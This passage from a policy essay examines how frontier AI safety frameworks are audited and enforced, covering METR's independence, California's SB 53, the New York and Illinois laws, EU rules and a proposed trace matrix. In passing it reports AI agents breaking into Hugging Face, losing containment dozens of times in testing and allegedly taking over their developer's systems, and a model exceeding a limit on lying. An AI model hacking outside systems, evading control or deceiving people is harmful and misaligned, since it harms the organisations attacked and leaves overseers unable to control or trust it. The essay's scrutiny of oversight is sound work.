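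The critic SE Gyges had already argued, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that such an arrangement could not work because METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

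METR's published reviews are fairly good evidence that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In the August 2026 Risk Report alone, it found the case on misalignment far from adequate and questioned a threshold finding in the section on automated research. But in its May, October and November reviews, it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk. That could be because the risk was low, or because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill hesitates to disagree. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right without seeing the evidence.

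Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the company it evaluates. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose, but it could still lose access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator who needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building and use its systems arguably depends on it operationally.

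Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the US. Standard contracts would probably help most in the short term, if they guaranteed access for a fixed period and let auditors say publicly if a company ended that access early.

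In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. This would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly auditor. It also conflicts with redaction. For example, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of research acceleration.

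### Too few experts

Six people can't read everything a frontier developer produces. After Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Anthropic used Claude to review those. Embedded evaluators would probably have to use similar tools, and might rely on a company's model to find evidence against that model. They could reduce this risk by also using another company's model, and by planting known violations to see whether the search finds them.

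Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Dividing the work of a trace audit can make scarce expertise go further. Accountants and lawyers are used to checking whether a threshold predates a result or whether the right person signed a decision. Specialists could then focus on whether the test measures the named risk. Homewood's more ambitious design similarly combines an accounting firm with an evaluation firm.

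### Passing a vague framework

Even with full access, auditors can't fix a commitment that is too vague to break, such as a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about loss of control are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence about the risk. That is probably right for the overall level of risk, but it applies less to commitments such as running a named test or halting development, which an auditor can check now.

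Companies may also prefer loose promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic's legal framework for having no binding provisions on internal deployment, and that Amodei responded by defending the framework as necessary for flexibility. An auditor could find Anthropic compliant with that framework without learning whether its internal use of models was safe.

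Auditors can at least report their results in a way that keeps such a pass from looking better than it is. Suppose again that six of the 20 commitments in the invented framework are too vague to test. An auditor who confirmed that the company had kept the other 14 could truthfully report that there were no breaches in any of the 20. A much more informative report would say that 14 commitments were kept, none were broken and six were too vague to test.

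## What the gaps mean for enforcement

A commitment that is too vague for an auditor to test is also hard for a state to enforce, because the state must prove what the commitment required before it can prove that a company broke it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely on developers' own frameworks, and California's is already in force. Under such laws, a state may have no case if a trace link is missing.

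### How California makes a framework binding

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), each of them must publish a framework, follow it, and describe in it how the company approaches ten subjects:

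- using national, international and industry standards
- defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
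- securing the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the company so that all this happens
- managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The list includes a subject for every link in a trace chain. But a company only has to describe its "approach" to each subject, so it still chooses the tests, thresholds and actions, and whether to use risk tiers at all.

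The statute also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Mass manipulation would fall outside this definition, and a cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model step by step might too. Because the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, a company could argue that the state can't enforce promises about anything else.

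A separate provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless statement isn't protected. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape liability for claiming to have complied but still owe a penalty for not complying. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, good faith could help OpenAI defend what it told the public, but wouldn't by itself excuse missing safeguards.

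Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations, so a company that skipped the same test for three models might have committed one violation or three.

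### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally tougher. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how legislators replaced much of its text with text from California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, legislators also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation, originally $10 million, to $1 million, and lowered the cap for repeat violations to $3 million, a tenth of what it had been. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that Illinois chose the same $1 million and $3 million maximums.

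| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Required content | Ten subjects | Largely California's | Largely California's | Measurable risk tiers, for companies that sign the Code of Practice |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and the state's financial regulator | Attorney General | European Commission |
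| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |

New York's most useful difference from California may be its regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules. Depending on how far that power extends, the office might be able to require more precise frameworks without new legislation. The office will enforce some provisions and the Attorney General will enforce others, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*.

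Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), that duty and the duty to have a framework both begin in January 2028, a year after the law's disclosure and whistleblower rules. Auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts, and the company must publish a redacted version of their report. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that auditors will assess the company's internal controls and its "substantial compliance" with the law. A company that missed one test out of twenty might still meet that standard. The company also chooses its auditor, but the legal duty makes auditors less dependent on its goodwill because it can't simply stop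 having audits.

The EU's rules depend less on what a company has promised. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their frameworks say, so a vague framework is a weaker defence in the EU than in California. The European Commission would still have to show that a company's precautions were inadequate, which can be as hard as proving that it broke a vague promise. Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and following it is one way to show compliance. The table gives the fines in the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

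### What a regulator would have to prove

A state that accuses a company of breaking its framework has to show that the conditions for a commitment were met and that the company didn't do what it promised. Each kind of missing link leaves a different part of this unproven.

| Missing link | What the regulator has to prove | Where the case would probably fail | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The model had the ability that triggers the commitment | Nobody measured it at the time | OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy |
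| Threshold | The result was high enough to require action | The company answers that it wasn't | Google published no alert threshold for Gemini 3.1 Pro's AI research score |
| Required action | The company did less than it promised | Almost anything can be "appropriate" | OpenAI's legal framework sets no fixed mitigation for its top cyber tier |
| Responsible party | People at the company had no good reason to believe a false statement | Each executive relied on someone else | xAI's 2025 framework didn't make clear who could stop a release |
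| Current document | A particular wording applied on a particular day | The company points to a newer or narrower text | OpenAI narrowed its misalignment rule in a system card |

A missing test is probably the hardest gap to repair. The regulator would need evidence of what the model could do at the time, but the company may since have updated or withdrawn it. SB 53 doesn't give the Attorney General a right to test models. The Attorney General could instead challenge the framework, since the penalty also applies to a company that fails to publish "a compliant document". If a framework doesn't describe how the company assesses models against its thresholds, the Attorney General could argue, without evidence about any model, that it isn't compliant. A company that had written "our experts decide" would reply that expert judgment is its approach. No court appears to have ruled on how much detail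 the statute requires.

A missing threshold may be easier to fix, because the number may exist in the company's files. When a company redacts a document it publishes under SB 53, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. But those requirements don't help with a threshold that staff agreed on in a meeting and never wrote down.

The lack of a named responsible party hinders enforcement least under this law, because the penalty falls on the company and the state doesn't need to find the person who should have acted. Identifying individuals matters more in a case about misleading statements, where good faith depends on what people at the company knew.

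A company may also lawfully weaken its framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change with a justification within 30 days, but doesn't require the justification to be a good one. If a company removes a commitment just before releasing a model that would have broken it, the regulator can only dispute whether the notice was adequate. Qualified wording also makes enforcement uncertain. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, the company had promised to use tiers only where this was "appropriate and practicable".

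By contrast, one of xAI's models plainly exceeded the company's limit on lying in August 2025. If SB 53 had been in force, the Attorney General could have built most of the case from two public documents, the framework and the model card. xAI's main defence would have been that it had said only that it "may utilize" its thresholds.

When the documents aren't enough, the state depends heavily on people inside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and predicts that enforcement will rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that their employer has broken the law. Precise commitments also help these employees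 report violations, because skipping a named test is an obvious violation, whereas people may disagree about whether safeguards were "appropriate".

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. They might fill a gap for the state in a chain about internal deployment, but only if the company did an assessment.

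### The incentive to be vague

If the state can enforce only what companies promise, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a certain commitment this year. If the commitment is precise, the state could prove a breach 80% of the time. If it is vague, the state could prove one only 5% of the time. With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost is:

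- precise: 0.10 × 0.80 × $1,000,000 = $80,000
- vague: 0.10 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

Being vague saves the company $75,000, which a developer with annual revenues of $500 million earns in about 80 minutes, so the fine alone is too small to explain much of the vagueness. Legal fees, bad publicity and the risk of having to hand over internal documents probably matter more, and they too fall mainly on companies whose promises are clear enough to sue over.

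The example also shows a problem with simply raising fines. Under the $10 million maximum in the earlier version of SB 53, the company would have saved $750,000 by being vague. Larger penalties do more to discourage companies from breaking precise promises, but they also give companies a stronger reason not to make such promises.

The ban on misleading statements may have a similar effect. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* argues that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption should weaken that reason, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer silence to a statement the company would have to defend in court.

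OpenAI's two frameworks are the best evidence that the incentive is real, because the one it presents under California's law lacks the halt clause found in the other. xAI dropped all its numerical limits six months after the law took effect. Both companies acted as the incentive would predict, though neither case proves a motive. OpenAI describes its legal framework as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements, and xAI had found real faults in its honesty test.

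### What pushes the other way

Minimum content rules counter these gaps most directly. They stop a company from omitting a subject, but SB 53's rules do little to make the company precise about it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the statute against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. xAI's June 2026 framework, for example, refers to risk tiers that it doesn't contain, and California hasn't publicly challenged it.

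Reputation has some effect, since the nonprofits that rank companies give better scores for clearer thresholds. But the top-ranked companies still have weak frameworks, and Anthropic stayed among them after it dropped its pause commitment.

Large customers could do more by asking for named tests and thresholds in their contracts. A bank that buys an AI system already checks its suppliers' security, so the request wouldn't be unusual. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who aren't customers, so the bank has little reason to pay for the extra precaution.

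Investors would lose money if a company caused a disaster or faced a long lawsuit, but also if it kept an expensive promise to stop. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for faster research. The risk of being sued over a misleading filing should encourage accuracy, but it may also lead a company's lawyers to remove any promise they aren't sure the company can keep.

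### California's case against OpenAI

A company with a vague framework can still be subject to older laws that don't depend on the framework. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. At the end of September, his office announced a subpoena and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

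California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

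These laws let the state avoid several of the gaps in a trace chain. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) lists the main claims, including that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. To prove this, the state doesn't need a published threshold or a promise to act on it. The state can also ask the court to order changes at OpenAI, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

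OpenAI's own promises still matter to the case. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public by describing its monitoring and test environments as secure. If these claims succeed, companies may learn that they can't escape liability by writing a vague framework. They may also publish fewer reassuring statements, because such statements could expose them to liability.

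The complaint also shows how hard it can be to get internal records, even with a subpoena. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI had answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, an investigator can't count on quickly getting the dated thresholds and decision records needed to complete a trace chain.

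OpenAI's legal framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's AI law, but the state sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. This is reasonable for a case about the conduct of the whole business, though it means an auditor can't assume that the entity named in a framework will be the one sued.

California had used another source of leverage a year earlier, when OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General's Office says it negotiated concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". A negotiated promise can be more demanding than one a company writes alone, but the state can't rely on every developer needing its approval for something.

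As of early December 2026, no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. The suit against OpenAI is only weeks old, and its claims remain allegations.

### Who should write the standards

One view is that the law should make companies disclose their practices without setting the standards they must meet. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The history of the tests supports this. If a legislature had set a score limit on a biology test in 2024, every leading model would probably exceed it now. Leaving the standards open also lets companies try different methods, and lets lawmakers see which ones work before they require any.

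The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking its own frameworks, and Gallagher, who writes for the project, has argued that Anthropic designed its legal framework to be easy to follow. If companies respond to enforcement by promising less, somebody else has to write at least part of the standard. A regulator or an independent standards body could do this, as in aviation and medicine. The main risk is that it would choose tests that are easy to administer, and that companies would then do little beyond them.

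*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, says that early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape California's approach for years. It favours trusting companies to design their own risk management while the government verifies their claims, and it calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who advised on the report, has since joined OpenAI, and one of the report's writers now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, so people involved in this debate are already in a position to influence how the law works.

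Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks it lacks verification. The second description fits the statute better. The state receives reports, hears from whistleblowers and can sue, but it has no routine inspections or audits. "Trust but verify" would describe the law well if California added the means to verify.

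OpenAI's proposal would add a duty that doesn't depend on anyone's framework. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. The July attack on Hugging Face had triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules, which is understandable from the text, since most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

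The amendment would close a real gap, and it is much easier to determine whether a company monitored a model than whether its safeguards were appropriate. But OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could both get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. An agent that took over OpenAI's own systems, as the state alleges some did, wouldn't meet that definition. The amendment also wouldn't require any company to name a test or a threshold. California doesn't appear to have adopted it yet.

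As a compromise between open and fixed standards, the law could require every framework to contain a test, a threshold, an action and a responsible party for each catastrophic risk, and let the company choose them. A company could still set a weak threshold, but it would have to do so in public, where critics could compare it with its competitors' thresholds.

Companies might challenge such a rule in court. xAI has argued that a different California law, on disclosing training data, violates its right to free speech and is too vague. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) summarises the state's reply that the law requires only factual, commercial information and gives enough guidance. A test name and a score are facts of this kind, so a rule requiring them would be easier to defend than one requiring an opinion about how dangerous a model is.

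### What a required trace matrix would add

A trace matrix would be a practical format for this compromise. California already requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments for each new model, along with "other steps taken" to fulfil its framework, and a matrix would organise that information by commitment. To stop companies from leaving out inconvenient risks, the state could require at least seven rows, based on its definition of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks, other unsupervised serious crimes, and evading control.

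Here is an invented entry for cyberattacks:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | No outside release of a model that can attack a defended network by itself, unless safeguards pass their own test |
| Source | Framework version 4, in force since 1 February |
| Test | Twenty simulated networks with active defenders, run on the release version |
| Test threshold | Three successful attacks, fixed on 3 March |
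| Result | Five successful attacks, 20 April |
| Required action | Delay release until outside testers find no universal jailbreak in 500 hours |
| Responsible party | Head of safety; chief executive approves the release |
| Withheld | Descriptions of the networks, for cybersecurity reasons |

With the matrix, the regulator would no longer have to work out which test belonged to which promise. The dates would show whether the company chose the threshold before it saw the result. The Attorney General could see from an empty cell what to ask for first, and the matrix could help settle what counts as one violation. It would also make omissions riskier. A company can now say nothing about a missing test, but if it had to fill in the cell, a false entry could be a misleading statement about its compliance, which SB 53 already prohibits.

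The paperwork would take little staff time by the standards of these companies. Suppose a framework has 60 commitments, and each one's row takes two hours to fill in and another two for a second person to check, for a total of 240 hours. If the company then makes five releases or revisions a year, and each affects a quarter of the rows, it needs another 300 hours. The total of 540 hours is just under a third of one employee's working year. This estimate excludes running tests that don't yet exist, which would cost far more but is part of keeping the commitments rather than recording them.

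The more serious drawbacks come from how companies might respond. They may treat the matrix as paperwork to finish before a deadline, a familiar problem in engineering. They may also cut every commitment beyond the seven required rows, since each extra row is another commitment they could be caught breaking. A regulator could reduce that temptation by treating voluntary rows more leniently, for example by letting a company correct a first breach before penalizing it. Somebody also has to read the matrices. Illinois's auditors could do this from 2028, but California would need either a similar audit duty or more technical staff.

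### If Congress overrides the states

A federal law could change all of this, because SB 53 stops applying to the extent that federal law preempts it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

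The Senate negotiators' plan would more than replace what it removed, by giving the government the power to block unsafe models and placing a duty of care on AI companies. Under such a duty, a court would normally ask whether a company had taken reasonable precautions, regardless of what it had promised. A developer that had no test for a well-known danger might then look careless, so leaving the test out of its framework would no longer be the legally safe choice. If a federal law overrode state laws without imposing such a duty, developers' frameworks would be roughly where they were in 2025, when a company that broke its own safety commitments mainly risked its reputation.
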